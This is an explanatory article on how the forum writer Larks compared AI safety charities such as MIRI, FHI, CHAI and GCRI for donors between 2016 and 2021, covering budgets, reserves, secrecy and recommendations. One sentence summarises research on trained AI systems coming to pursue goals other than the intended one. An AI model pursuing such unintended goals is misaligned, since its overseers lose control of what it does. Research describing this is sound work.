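# How Larks's AI alignment reviews compared charities and advised donors

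## The first comparison in 2016: research output against budget

Larks's AI alignment reviews are six long articles, one published each December from 2016 to 2021, that survey the year's research on AI safety and compare the charities producing it. AI safety here means work to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Larks is the forum name of the author, who works in investment. The articles appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and on LessWrong, a related site. They were meant for donors who had already chosen AI risk as their cause and wanted to know which organisation to fund.

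In 2016 that was a hard question to answer from public sources. A donor could give to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group then known for mathematical work on AI safety, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, or about a dozen other groups. The field was quickly gaining money and institutions. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the start of the reviews in the same year as the launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also made AI safety a focus area that year and later became the field's largest funder. Several people had published assessments of single organisations, but Larks knew of nobody who had compared them.

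Larks drew on two models from outside the field. The first was GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health. GiveWell's *How We Work* lists four criteria: evidence that a programme works, lives saved or improved per dollar, room for more funding (how much more money the charity could use well) and transparency. The second was the securities analyst, who studies companies and advises investors on which shares to buy.

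GiveWell can estimate extra years of life, and a financial analyst can look at profits. Larks had no equivalent measure, because nobody can observe how far a theorem lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and warned readers that the comparison would involve a great deal of judgement. GiveWell concedes that its own work needs judgement too, but a reader who disputes one of its estimates can often trace the disagreement to a particular number. A reader who disputes Larks's ranking has to go back to the papers and form an opinion of them.

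### How the comparison worked

Larks began by reading the year's papers on AI risk. Because the review came out in December 2016, it would miss that month's papers, so it included those from December 2015 instead. It mostly left out blog posts, conferences and outreach. One year is a small sample for a group with a handful of researchers, and Larks could only hope that output did not vary much from year to year.

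Larks then judged each paper on its contribution and its replaceability. Contribution meant how much the paper added on a problem that matters for safety, such as the strategic situation around AI or how a machine should act when it is unsure what is right. Replaceability meant how likely it was that someone else would have done the same research anyway. If machine-learning researchers with no interest in safety would soon have written a paper, the donors who paid for it changed little. MIRI did very well on replaceability, because Larks thought that hardly anyone outside MIRI would have produced its work on "agent foundations", the attempt to define a reasoning, self-aware agent mathematically.

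Most of the papers had several authors, often at different institutions, so Larks had to divide the credit. Larks assumed that the first author had done most of the work and that contributions dropped sharply after that, as is usual outside fields like economics that list authors alphabetically. If an author belonged to both a university and an organisation concerned with existential risk, Larks credited the organisation. If an author belonged to two such organisations, Larks chose one, assigning Stuart Armstrong to FHI rather than MIRI, for example. Larks acknowledged that this policy penalises organisations for having outside co-authors, when they should be rewarded if such collaboration helps a small field grow.

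Larks then compared each organisation's output with its budget to get a rough average cost-effectiveness, or results per dollar across all spending. A donor cares about marginal cost-effectiveness, the results of the next dollar, so Larks finished by considering why the two might differ.

This last step is the least developed part of the 2016 review. Larks reported that none of the organisations consulted had said they were not looking for more donations, as one would expect of charities. Larks also suspected that very small groups lose some advantages as they grow, since their founders work for little and they have few coordination problems, while larger groups have already lost these advantages. At both MIRI and FHI, people other than the founders had done the best work of the year, which Larks took as a good sign.

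Donors had better evidence of what an additional donation would do, at least for MIRI. MIRI (2016) told donors on its fundraiser page that it had about 14 months of reserves against a planned 2017 budget of $2–2.2 million. It wanted at least $750,000 and expected donations beyond $1.25 million to make little difference to its plans for the year. Larks reported MIRI's spending but not its reserves, and introduced a formula for reserves only in later reviews.

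### The reasons behind the method

Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, although a donor who admired a particular paper could have paid its lead author directly. Larks gave two reasons. Judging organisations keeps them accountable. And if only the researchers' skill matters, it makes little difference which organisation employs them, unless organisations differ in whom they hire, in which case the donor is judging institutions again. The first reason seems sound, but the second depends on the same people being at work whoever gets the money, and people in this field moved often. Jan Leike, the lead author of one of Larks's favourite papers of 2016, wrote it at the Australian National University and by December was at Google DeepMind with a tie to FHI. A gift to any of those institutions would not have bought more work like that paper.

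Larks acknowledged that judging past output favours established groups, but argued that most new organisations had enough money to run for a few years, after which donors could look at what they had produced. If the starting money was too little to produce any research, a bit more was unlikely to help. Larks allowed an exception where funding has a threshold, so that perhaps $6 million attracts a critical mass of talent and $5.9 million does not. The argument is weaker for a group that has always been poor than for a well-funded newcomer, because the poor group's thin record may only reflect its budget. Open Philanthropy had set out the opposite policy in an April 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", which argued that a few great successes account for most of philanthropy's impact and that a funder who demands strong evidence first will miss them.

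Larks valued technical papers more than other kinds of research because they signal quality to donors and mainstream researchers, and because their results accumulate. A new theorem rarely makes an old one useless, while a new overview of the field's open problems tends to replace the last one. Yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Larks called arguably the best paper of the year, was such an overview.

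Open Philanthropy also tested the claim about signalling directly. Before granting MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had technical advisers and outside academics review MIRI's recent work. They found most of it "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. This review overlapped only partly with Larks's. Larks discussed three of the five results it covered, and two of those only briefly because the third, *Logical Induction*, had superseded them. No outside academic had reviewed *Logical Induction*, which MIRI had not yet written up. A year later a leading machine-learning researcher reviewed it very favourably, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million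 over three years. The favourable review supports Larks's opinion of the paper, but gives less support to the view that such work makes AI safer, about which Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance.

Larks also disagreed with Open Philanthropy's decision to favour papers by newer staff, made partly to see what an additional hire would contribute. Larks argued that companies sometimes "buy growth" to hide a weakening core business, and that a charity's productive recruits could likewise hide a decline among its longer-serving staff. This is a fair warning about the organisation as a whole, but recruits' output is still relevant to donors because additional donations pay for new hires.

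Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general population was probably harmful in expectation. AI risk looks like a textbook case for regulation, because developers impose a danger on everyone else. But Larks argued that governments consult experts when they make technical policy, so no useful law would pass until leading AI researchers agreed that one was needed. Campaigning before then could delay that agreement. Researchers might see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of technology, like those who fought genetically modified food, and come to treat safety as a burden to evade.

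This claim rested on analogy and impression. Most of the argument also concerns pressing governments for regulation, which is different from informing the public. One reader replied that caution suits people who think events are going well, but that a pessimist should accept more risk and might think success requires much of the population to understand the problem. Open Philanthropy also chose not to make a rule of avoiding controversy, because many of philanthropy's great successes had involved changing social norms.

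### The 2016 decision

Larks named five pieces of work as the most valuable of the year:

- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out research problems that mainstream machine-learning researchers could take up. Its authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so none of the charities under comparison earned much credit.
- *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, from MIRI, showed how programs with limited computing power can prove things about one another and so cooperate.
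- *Logical Induction*, also from MIRI, gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has yet proved. It treats them as securities in a market and requires that no trader can exploit the prices very much.
- *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* described agents that each give some probability to the others' actual behaviour. MIRI got part of the credit, because Leike was the lead author.
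- Work on interruptibility, meaning the design of systems that people can safely stop, came from Armstrong at FHI and Laurent Orseau at DeepMind.

MIRI therefore had two of the five and part of a third, and FHI had a share of one. MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and FHI about $1.4 million, so MIRI's output had to be worth 25% more than FHI's for the two to tie on average cost-effectiveness. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FHI because its budget also paid for work on other subjects. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists biotechnology safety and broad questions of strategy alongside its AI work.

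Larks's closing argument weighed relevance against replaceability, because budgets did not settle the choice between FHI and MIRI. Larks thought FHI's work was more likely to be useful because it addressed the problem more directly. Engineers might build general AI in a way that made MIRI's mathematics irrelevant, for instance by adding more layers to a neural network. But if MIRI was right about the problem, its work was more important, and Larks believed no one else would do it. In effect, Larks multiplied three quantities: the chance that the research proves useful, its importance if it does, and the chance that nobody else would have done it. Larks put no numbers on them, so a reader who thought MIRI's approach a little less likely to succeed could reverse the ranking while agreeing with everything else.

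Larks published the decision in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Larks advised giving to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI, and also planned to make a smaller donation to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI was a very small group that had spent about $170,000, a tenth of MIRI's budget. Larks thought that no one in industry was likely to have written its two AI strategy papers, one of which had changed Larks's thinking.

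A reader asked why Larks split the gift. A small donor ordinarily does the most good by giving everything to the charity that can best use an extra dollar. Splitting makes more sense for someone who expects to influence enough other donations that their first-choice charity would start to run out of good uses for the money.

Three better-known organisations got nothing. CHAI had opened in August and had no record to judge, but it already had more than $5 million, so Larks proposed to wait and see what it produced. OpenAI reportedly had pledges of $1 billion, which left little for a small donor to add. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University had helped win £10 million for a new institute there, but its website listed no published research, years after the founders had announced CSER. CSER told Larks it had several papers in peer review but could not share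 them yet.

Others reached a similar shortlist by asking what an additional donation would achieve. That December, Open Philanthropy published two staff members' suggestions for individual donors. Daniel Dewey named MIRI and FHI as reasonably strong options. Nick Beckstead, who had once worked at FHI, put MIRI first because its funding gap looked larger. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) reasoned that most technical safety work was short of talent, whereas MIRI had people in mind to hire and had just missed its fundraising target. Larks gave Cotton-Barratt's endorsement little weight in choosing between MIRI and FHI, because Cotton-Barratt worked at FHI and could not properly have donated there.

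### Conflicts of interest

Larks followed the example of securities analysts in conduct as well as method. The SEC, the American securities regulator, notes that analysts must generally disclose possible conflicts of interest, and it cautions investors against relying on a recommendation alone. Larks disclosed ties to both main recipients, having interned at MIRI under its earlier name and applied for a job at FHI. Larks also disclosed having volunteered briefly at part of the Centre for Effective Altruism and having friends at many of the organisations. Larks sent drafts to MIRI, FHI, GCRI, CSER and two other groups, though CSER was too busy with its annual conference to comment.

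Larks harshly criticized Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, calling its relationship disclosures "painful to read" and arguing that analysts should not share a house with the people they assess or date their colleagues. Larks also objected that the review never compared MIRI with any other recipient. Readers can no longer check the complaint about disclosures against the page. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it generally stopped publishing such statements in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

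Open Philanthropy defended its approach in its essay on hits-based giving, arguing that the people who best understand a small field will often be friends, and that a funder who excludes them could miss its best grants. Staff were to tell the people approving each grant about any such ties and to seek out opposing views. These rules may protect the funder's own decisions, but they do little for an outside donor, who sees only the published review.

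### First responses

MIRI publicised the comparison in its newsletter and on its fundraiser page. Bensinger (2016) wrote one neutral line in *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter*, saying that an investment analyst had reviewed MIRI and other organisations. The day before, MIRI had updated its fundraiser page to list the review as one of four "external endorsements", alongside those of Dewey, Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt. That label fits Larks's decision but leaves out the doubts Larks expressed. Larks had written that MIRI's turn towards machine learning might be a mistake and had questioned whether MIRI's mathematics would ever apply.

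Most forum readers were grateful, and one asked Larks to repeat the review the next year. The most substantial challenge came from a commenter who had ties to FHI and CSER and had benefited from GCRI's help. The commenter urged donors to think harder about GCRI, writing that it had done useful analysis on very little money and that its members had been generous with expertise and introductions, which a count of papers would not include. GCRI was also badly placed to attract large funders, the commenter argued, so it had never had the chance to show what it could do. This was the weak point in Larks's rule about track records. The commenter conceded that the case for GCRI was weaker for AI safety alone than for global catastrophic risks in general.

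## 2017 and 2018: reserves, secret research and the decision not to fund MIRI

Larks repeated the comparison in December 2017, again judging each organisation's papers against its budget, but with fewer candidates. FHI, which Larks had recommended the year before, asked to be left out. Larks gave no opinion on donating to FHI, but said it had an impressive list of publications and would otherwise have been a strong candidate. CHAI had now produced research that Larks thought good, but it was not looking for more money.

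MIRI was still a candidate but had become harder to judge. When Larks asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to posts on its online research forum. Three of them posed and solved a problem about how agents in a game can form stable models of one another. Larks considered the posts work in progress and gave credit only for finished papers. Larks accepted that academic publishing is inefficient and that MIRI exists partly to do what universities cannot, but argued that funders and would-be researchers can hardly evaluate work that nobody has written up. Several of the papers MIRI did finish mainly explained older results, and Larks had already given credit for *Logical Induction* in 2016.

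MIRI's ranking depended heavily on this rule. Larks thought that MIRI's research might have sped up since 2016 if the forum posts counted, but that 2017 was a weak year if they did not. If the papers eventually appear, the rule only delays credit. Larks worried that they might never appear, and that MIRI's work would become "increasingly illegible from the outside".

Larks nevertheless decided on significant donations to MIRI and GCRI, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. Larks still thought MIRI was attempting something unlikely to succeed that nobody else would try, and was relieved that its turn towards machine learning had changed its research less than expected. GCRI stood out for how much it produced on a small budget. It spent about $117,000 in 2017, a sixteenth of the roughly $1.9 million Larks reported for MIRI. This was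 less than GCRI had spent in 2016, because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. AI Impacts had a budget of about $60,000, and its main achievement was a survey asking hundreds of AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Larks stated the decision in only two sentences and did not explain why AI Impacts should get so much less than GCRI.

Larks also wanted the field to have more well-informed donors, because so much of its money depended on one person. Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead also ran the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and regrants them. The LTFF had made one smallish grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money. The Centre for Effective Altruism replaced the fund's management in 2018 after criticism on the forum. Larks doubted this would solve the problem, since the old management had presumably come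 across plenty of possible grants. A reader replied that the new managers probably had no other large source of money, so they would have to make grants from the fund, and Larks agreed that this was a good point.

### How long the money would last

In 2018 Larks added a measure of how urgently each organisation needed donations:

reserves in years = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for that year)

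The subtraction leaves the part of the budget that the charity must cover from savings or new donations. Counting a grant in both the numerator and the denominator would make the charity look richer than it is. Several organisations used more complicated calculations, but Larks wanted one that would work for all of them. Some were much more open about their finances than others, so Larks called the results "suggestive only".

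AI Impacts had just over $400,000 and planned to spend about $360,000 in 2019, so it had enough for a little over a year. It had spent only about $90,000 in 2018, and at that rate the money would have lasted more than four years.

The choice of budget mattered just as much for GCRI. It had about $280,000, enough for two years at its 2018 spending of $140,000. But it wanted to raise $1.5 million over three years and spend about $500,000 a year, and at that rate it had enough for little more than six months. Most of the $280,000 came from a single recent donation of $250,000, without which GCRI had less than three months of spending in reserve. Larks wondered whether it was fair to count money that had arrived after some other groups had reported their finances. GCRI said it would use the donation mainly to fund two staff members during 2019.

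A formula based on next year's budget makes any group with plans to grow look short of money. That is useful to a donor who wants to pay for the growth, but it is weak evidence that the group would otherwise close. Larks recognised this with GCRI, noting that it was not about to disband because many of its staff were part-time and it could cut costs easily.

Larks also made estimates for Ought and the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Ought was a new San Francisco group testing whether people and machines can answer hard questions by breaking them into small steps. FRI, part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, studied how to prevent futures containing vast suffering.

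| Organisation | Annual budget | Estimated reserves |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $4.8 million | 1.5 years |
| CHAI | $3 million | 2 years, including grants promised but not yet paid |
| CSER | $1 million | 1.25 years |
| Ought | $1 million | 0.5 years |
| FRI | $925,000 | 1.5 years |

The MIRI figures came from MIRI itself. MIRI (2018) estimated that it would spend $4.4–5.5 million in 2019, depending mostly on how many people it hired and excluding the cost of moving to new offices. It spent about $3.5 million in 2018, a level it had not expected to reach until 2019.

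Larks did not fully accept a charity's claim to need money if it already had a year of reserves. Reserves protect a charity against donors' whims, which matters if charities are expensive to close and restart. But money held in reserve is not funding research at that charity or any other, and future donors can pay for future work. Larks also thought that a charity with large reserves is more likely to "go rogue", because it no longer has to convince donors of its value.

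Larks then asked what would happen if donors wanted charities to hold smaller reserves than the charities wanted. A cautious charity might cut its activities to make its money last. Donors would see a smaller budget and decide that it needed smaller reserves, so it would cut again, until its budget reached zero and the money went to groups that spent it faster. Larks considered this a good outcome, since donations would turn into research sooner. But the argument assumes that a group's caution about money is unrelated to the quality of its research, and donors might lose a good team this way.

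One reader objected that a charity that aimed for 12 months of reserves and held one fundraising drive a year would be close to bankruptcy every year. Most charities could raise the money in time if they did nothing else, but not having to worry about it is valuable. With 18 months of reserves, a charity whose annual drive went badly would still have at least six months to find a solution.

Larks replied that charities raise money in two waves, one in December and one over the rest of the year. A group with 12 months of reserves at the start of December could raise nothing in either wave and still survive until the next December, when donors could rescue it. But Larks conceded that a 12-month threshold was rather unfair to other December donors, since it meant holding back in case they gave first, and that 18 months might be more reasonable. By that standard, CSER and AI Impacts had too little,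 MIRI and FRI had just enough, and only CHAI had more than it needed.

### Matching and pre-funded contracts

Larks also objected to donation matching for a particular charity, calling it "somewhat dishonest" despite having once provided such a match. A match adds nothing if the matching donor would have given the money anyway. Larks did not object to matching schemes that let donors choose the charity, such as an employer's programme, and urged readers to use them in full.

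Larks applied the same criticism to Open Philanthropy, which sometimes limited its funding to half of what a charity needed. Some charities presented this to other donors as a one-for-one match. Larks thought that at best the limit made charities spend money on marketing and donors spend time on research, and at worst it left good projects unfunded.

MIRI had outside matching in both years. Larks described $1 million of the 2017 matching as somewhat plausibly real, meaning that MIRI would not have received it otherwise. A LessWrong reader pointed out that this made the 2017 split between MIRI and GCRI look odd. If only donations to MIRI were matched, it would be better to give everything to MIRI that year and everything to GCRI the next time. The reader's argument is sound if the match was real and GCRI could wait, though GCRI had less money to operate on in the meantime.

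The other arrangement was pre-funded contracts. Larks understood that Oxford University required institutes to have the money for a researcher's whole contract, usually four or five years, before hiring. Hiring someone who cost $100,000 a year would then require $400,000 or $500,000 at the start, most of which would go unspent for years. Larks counted this against FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, a newer Oxford group working mainly on philosophy, despite thinking highly of their research. This is consistent with Larks's dislike of large reserves, since in both cases donors pay now for work done much later.

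### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Its *2018 Update* (2018) gave several reasons, including that MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen task and could not predict whether its insights would also help people build more powerful AI.

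It illustrated the problem with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes upper and lower bounds on a result, so users know how large the error might be. It makes calculations more reliable without making them faster, and if MIRI's ideas were like that, MIRI should share them widely. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and publishing ideas like that might speed up the technology MIRI was worried about.

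MIRI also reported that its researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, because they did not have to check each idea for danger before pursuing it. It saw little value in explaining half-formed ideas that few outsiders would use. But it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get feedback and raise money, since donors would see less of its work. It thought it could accept these drawbacks partly because money was less of a constraint than before.

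Larks found the policy "very awkward to deal with". A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI's secret research would add to its public work, but it now seemed that nearly all its work would be secret. Larks wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018, apart from a few pieces such as an introduction to its research on agents. This is a little harsh, because MIRI also listed some smaller recent results and two forthcoming papers, but even with those, its output for the year was small for a group of its size.

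Larks saw a strong case for funding secret research. Some findings might be infohazards, meaning true information that could cause harm if it spread. A donor who insists on seeing results gives researchers a reason to publish dangerous ones or to avoid risky questions. If saving the world requires secret research, someone has to do it, and Larks was not sure anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

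But Larks also thought that donors cannot pay people just for saying that their work is important and secret. MIRI might have produced nothing worth publishing, or its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets. They might even be doing something bad and not want to be caught. Larks thought an outside donor could not tell whether any of this was true, but did not claim that it was. Secrecy could also harm the field by hiding its best work from people deciding whether to join.

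Larks considered a few ways donors could deal with the secrecy. They could trust researchers of exceptional moral character, but Larks did not think MIRI's staff met that standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but Larks knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. Donors could also hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. Only review by large donors would let small donors learn whether the research was any good, and it would not require MIRI to publish anything.

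Larks had given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but wrote in the encoded conclusion, "I cannot in good faith do so this year". The main reason was MIRI's lack of disclosure. Larks added that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation except perhaps FHI.

Other donors kept giving. MIRI raised $946,981 from 345 people in its 2018 fundraiser, passing its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). The total does not show how many others chose not to give because of the policy.

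### Where the money went in 2018

Larks chose CHAI and GCRI. Larks reviewed CHAI in detail for the first time that year and was impressed by the quality and volume of its research. Larks also thought CHAI had more room for funding than FHI, which had received $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy for three years, seemed to lack talent more than money, and did not answer Larks's emails about donations. Larks chose CHAI even though it was in Berkeley and Larks mildly preferred groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

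Larks compared GCRI directly with CSER and favored GCRI. Both studied several catastrophic risks and mostly wrote about strategy, but GCRI's budget was about a seventh of CSER's, and Larks was not sure that GCRI's total output was smaller. According to GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates*, the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff published six papers and briefed the US Congress on AI and national security. Its *2018 Annual Report* argued that GCRI's small size was holding it back.

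GCRI had also told Larks things in confidence that may have affected the decision. Readers therefore had to take part of the case for GCRI on trust, in the same review where Larks turned down MIRI for its secrecy. The two cases differ because GCRI's research was public and Larks had at least heard the private information.

Larks gave nothing to AI Impacts, although it was in a similar position to GCRI. Larks considered its plan to hire new people much riskier than GCRI's plan, which was mainly to give existing part-time staff full-time work. AI Impacts also had enough money to try its expansion in 2019, and Larks might donate later if it went well. Larks judged FRI adequately funded, and worried more about it taking risky action on its own than about other groups doing so. An FRI employee replied that its staff held a range of views, and that FRI actively discouraged rash action by people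 who shared its concern with suffering.

The decision about Ought is harder to explain. Larks called it a very valuable project and was torn about donating, but concluded that it needed money slightly less than some other groups did. Yet Ought had about half a year of reserves, while CHAI had about two years, which exceeded both the one-year threshold and the 18 months that Larks later accepted. Larks had also counted MIRI's and FRI's finances against them, though both had fewer years of reserves than CHAI.

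Ought had applied for another grant from Open Philanthropy, and Larks may have passed it over because Larks expected the application to succeed, although Ought said that it would still have room for more funding afterwards. Larks also admitted to understanding Ought's work less well than that of other groups, partly because Ought was new and not focused on publishing papers. A donor could reasonably prefer excellent research at a well-funded charity to uncertain research at a poorly funded one, but Larks gave need as the reason for passing over Ought, and Larks's own figures suggested that Ought had the greater need.

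Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Charities usually pay in advance for uncertain results, and a researcher is either employed or not. Larks's researchers would not have to apply, and the only condition would be having produced good work. This departed from the 2016 argument for judging organisations rather than people. It also removes much of the donor's uncertainty, since the donor can read the work before paying, but it most helps researchers who can afford to work unpaid until then.

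### Disclosures, withdrawals and replies

Larks disclosed more about possible conflicts of interest in these two reviews than in 2016. In 2017 Larks named the organisations where friends worked, including MIRI, FHI, CSER, CHAI and AI Impacts, and said there were none at GCRI. The 2018 list added Ought, BERI and several others. Larks declared no financial ties beyond donations and no romantic ties to anyone who had worked at any of the groups. Larks suggested that readers worried about bias could give more weight to the organisations where Larks had no friends, but noted knowing less about them. The 2018 decisions show no simple favouritism, since Larks funded one group where friends worked and one where none did, and refused MIRI despite having friends and a past internship there.

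Larks again sent drafts to the organisations, but still had a dispute with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). After the 2018 review came out, BERI asked Larks to remove its section. Larks agreed "reluctantly", as a professional courtesy, and withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate. Like FHI's request the year before, this left donors with a less complete comparison. Companies usually cannot stop a securities analyst from covering them. If a review lets organisations opt out, it may lose those that expect to do badly, though nothing suggests that this was FHI's or BERI's reason.

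CSER's executive director replied to criticism of its output in the comments on both years' reviews, and had a good answer to Larks's 2016 complaint that it had gone several years without publishing research. CSER's first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015. Before that, the director had been its only employee, working part-time to raise money and set up the centre. Most of the other early researchers started in mid-2016, and their papers had to go through peer review, so 2018 was the first year that gave a fair idea of CSER's normal output.

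The director also listed 14 publications from the period that Larks's 2018 review had not covered. Only two were labelled as being about AI, and many of the rest concerned biodiversity or disaster policy, so they barely affect a comparison of AI safety research. But Larks had preferred GCRI to CSER based on their total output across all risks, and the missing papers weaken the suggestion that GCRI might have produced as much as CSER. GCRI's far smaller budget remains the stronger part of Larks's case.

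## 2019 to 2021: the last three reviews and their recommendations

Larks kept the same basic plan for the last three reviews, but good uses for a small donor's money became harder to find. Much of the best research came from DeepMind and OpenAI, which small donors could hardly help, or from charities that already had plenty of money. Between 2019 and 2021, Larks's recommendations shifted from research groups to organisations that give researchers money or practical help, especially the LTFF.

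### Changes to the method

In 2019 Larks adopted the 18-month standard for reserves that came out of the previous year's debate. Larks also simplified the formula, dividing cash and promised grants by the whole of next year's budget. Suppose a charity spends $100,000 a year and has $100,000 in cash, plus a $50,000 grant for next year. The 2018 formula divides the cash by the $50,000 of next year's budget that the grant doesn't cover, which gives two years of reserves. The new formula divides the full $150,000 by the $100,000 budget, which gives a year and a half. The new formula is right if the grant ends after a year, but the money will last two years if the funder keeps renewing the grant.

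Two readers thought that even 18 months might be too little. GCRI's co-founder Seth Baum, speaking personally, worried that short reserves would deter senior people with families and better-paid alternatives. Another reader argued that a charity short of money has to impress donors quickly, even if this harms its research. In 2018, Larks had counted this pressure to impress donors as an advantage.

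Larks also began to gather other kinds of evidence. From 2020 Larks asked organisations about people who had joined or left, and found them much keener to mention arrivals than departures. The 2020 review reported citation counts by Riedel and Deibel for 2016 to 2020. By this measure, CHAI ranked second and MIRI third for technical safety research, while FHI ranked first and GCRI second for other work on AI safety. In 2021 Larks asked each organisation which other group it would most like donors to fund.

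Larks had no fixed rule for organisations that withheld their finances. FHI did not answer questions about donations in 2019 or 2020. After the 2020 review appeared, it wrote that it could not share the figures but would still welcome donations. In 2021 Oxford University had temporarily barred FHI from fundraising, for reasons Larks did not know. CSER and the Global Priorities Institute gave their budgets but said that reserves meant little for a university group, and Larks accepted this.

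Larks was also reluctant to criticise bad research by name. Larks thought the field's habit of quietly ignoring weak papers wasted newcomers' time, but mostly followed it to avoid conflict. One reader wanted more criticism, both public and private. Ignoring weak papers makes the reviews less useful to donors, who cannot tell whether Larks left out a paper because it was poor or because there was no time to read it.

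### The decisions

The table gives the budget each organisation planned for the following year, its estimated reserves and, where known, Larks's decision.

| Organisation | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Chosen: $2.15m, 2.2 years | Chosen: $2.2m, 1.8 years | $1.75m, 6.2 years |
| Ought | Chosen: $2.5m, 0.7 years | Not seeking public donations: $1.4m, 2.2 years | $2m, 1.9 years |
| GCRI | Chosen: $250,000, 1.2 years | Not mentioned in conclusion: $400,000, 1.5 years | $350,000, 1.7 years |
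| LTFF | Chosen | Chosen: granted about $1.5m that year | Favoured: granted about $4.96m that year |
| BERI | Not seeking public donations | Probable donation: $2.5m, 1 year | Favoured: $2m, 1.2 years |
| MIRI | Rejected: $6.8m, 1.4 years | Rejected: $6.5m, 2.1 years | Not fundraising: $6m, 5.2 years |
| FHI | Rejected: no figures | Rejected: no figures | No figures |
| CSER | Rejected: £1.1m | Praised, no direct gift: £1.2m | 1.3m (currency unclear) |
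| AI Impacts | Deferred: $325,000, 0.8 years | Not mentioned in conclusion: $200,000, 0.95 years | $650,000, 0.5 years |
| AI Safety Camp | Undecided: no figures | Not mentioned in conclusion: $53,000, 0.5 years | $153,400, 1.5 years |

In 2019 Larks chose CHAI, Ought, GCRI and the LTFF. CHAI had more than two years of reserves, and much of its work concerned nearer-term problems, but Larks was impressed by its research and saw few other ways to fund technical work on AI safety. Ought was one of those few, so Larks planned to support it after passing it over in 2018. Ought's attempts to answer questions by splitting them among many people seemed to have gone worse than it expected, but Larks did not hold this against Ought, because negative results are useful too.

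Larks was less sure about GCRI. It had meant to expand in 2019 and had taken on a second full-time employee, but it published less than before. GCRI attributed this partly to timing and partly to a greater focus on quality. Larks planned to donate in case timing was the problem, but wanted to see more from it the next year.

Larks rejected MIRI again because it did not disclose its work, and added that MIRI already had a large budget. Larks did so even though MIRI had contributed to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Larks called excellent. The paper describes how training an AI system for one goal can produce a system that pursues a different one.

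A reader also questioned MIRI's budget, calculating that $6 million for 18 staff came to about $333,000 each. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff and agreed that $142,000 was a reasonable estimate of average pay for 2020.

Larks thought FHI's research was among the best but doubted that it needed more money. CSER's work was too scattered for a donor concerned with AI, and its 2019 papers included one on animal feed and another on debt after Japan's 2011 earthquake. Larks wanted AI Impacts to finish its larger projects first. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme where newcomers do research together, might have received a donation if Larks had known more about its finances.

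In 2020 Larks chose CHAI and the LTFF, and also expected to give to BERI. Larks thought CHAI could make the best case for more money among the groups doing first-class technical research, but was a little worried that Rohin Shah, one of its strongest contributors, was leaving for DeepMind. BERI, which had withdrawn from the 2018 review, was now asking the public for donations. It hires engineers and assistants for university groups that would struggle to hire them under university rules. Larks hoped this would strengthen academic research while keeping it focused on catastrophic risk, but mainly worried that BERI depended heavily on a new director whom Larks hardly knew.

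BERI supported groups including CSER, which Larks now thought was more productive and better focused. Larks still would not endorse MIRI, because it had gone years without giving donors tangible evidence of what their money achieved. The conclusion did not mention GCRI, though donors could reasonably have expected a verdict because Larks had made further support depend on seeing more research.

One reader counted only four of 17 organisations publicly asking for money in 2020 and concluded that the field was not short of money. The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, answered that the LTFF wanted donations too. A CSER employee said that academic groups were always open to donations. A commenter speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, said that the institute was short of money for policy research and called the reader's conclusion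 potentially dangerous. Public appeals are a poor guide to whether a group could use more money.

In 2021 the recommendation moved further towards organisations that support other people's research. One reader who decoded the recommendation wished Larks had also named a research group, in case the LTFF, BERI and other "meta" organisations were not an option. The reader thought this would help larger funders and the LTFF itself.

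By then several of the research groups were rich. CHAI had about $11 million, and MIRI had about $30 million after large donations of cryptocurrency. Two new groups that Larks took seriously, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, were not looking for donations. But AI Impacts had only half a year of reserves and wanted to more than double its spending, so a shortage of research groups that needed money cannot fully explain the shift.

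BERI had about 1.2 years of reserves and still needed money. Larks warned that BERI rarely refused its partners' requests, so donors should support it only if they liked the groups it helped. A small donor could restrict a gift to one of those groups, but Larks guessed that BERI would then give that group correspondingly less of its other money.

### Judging a fund by its grants

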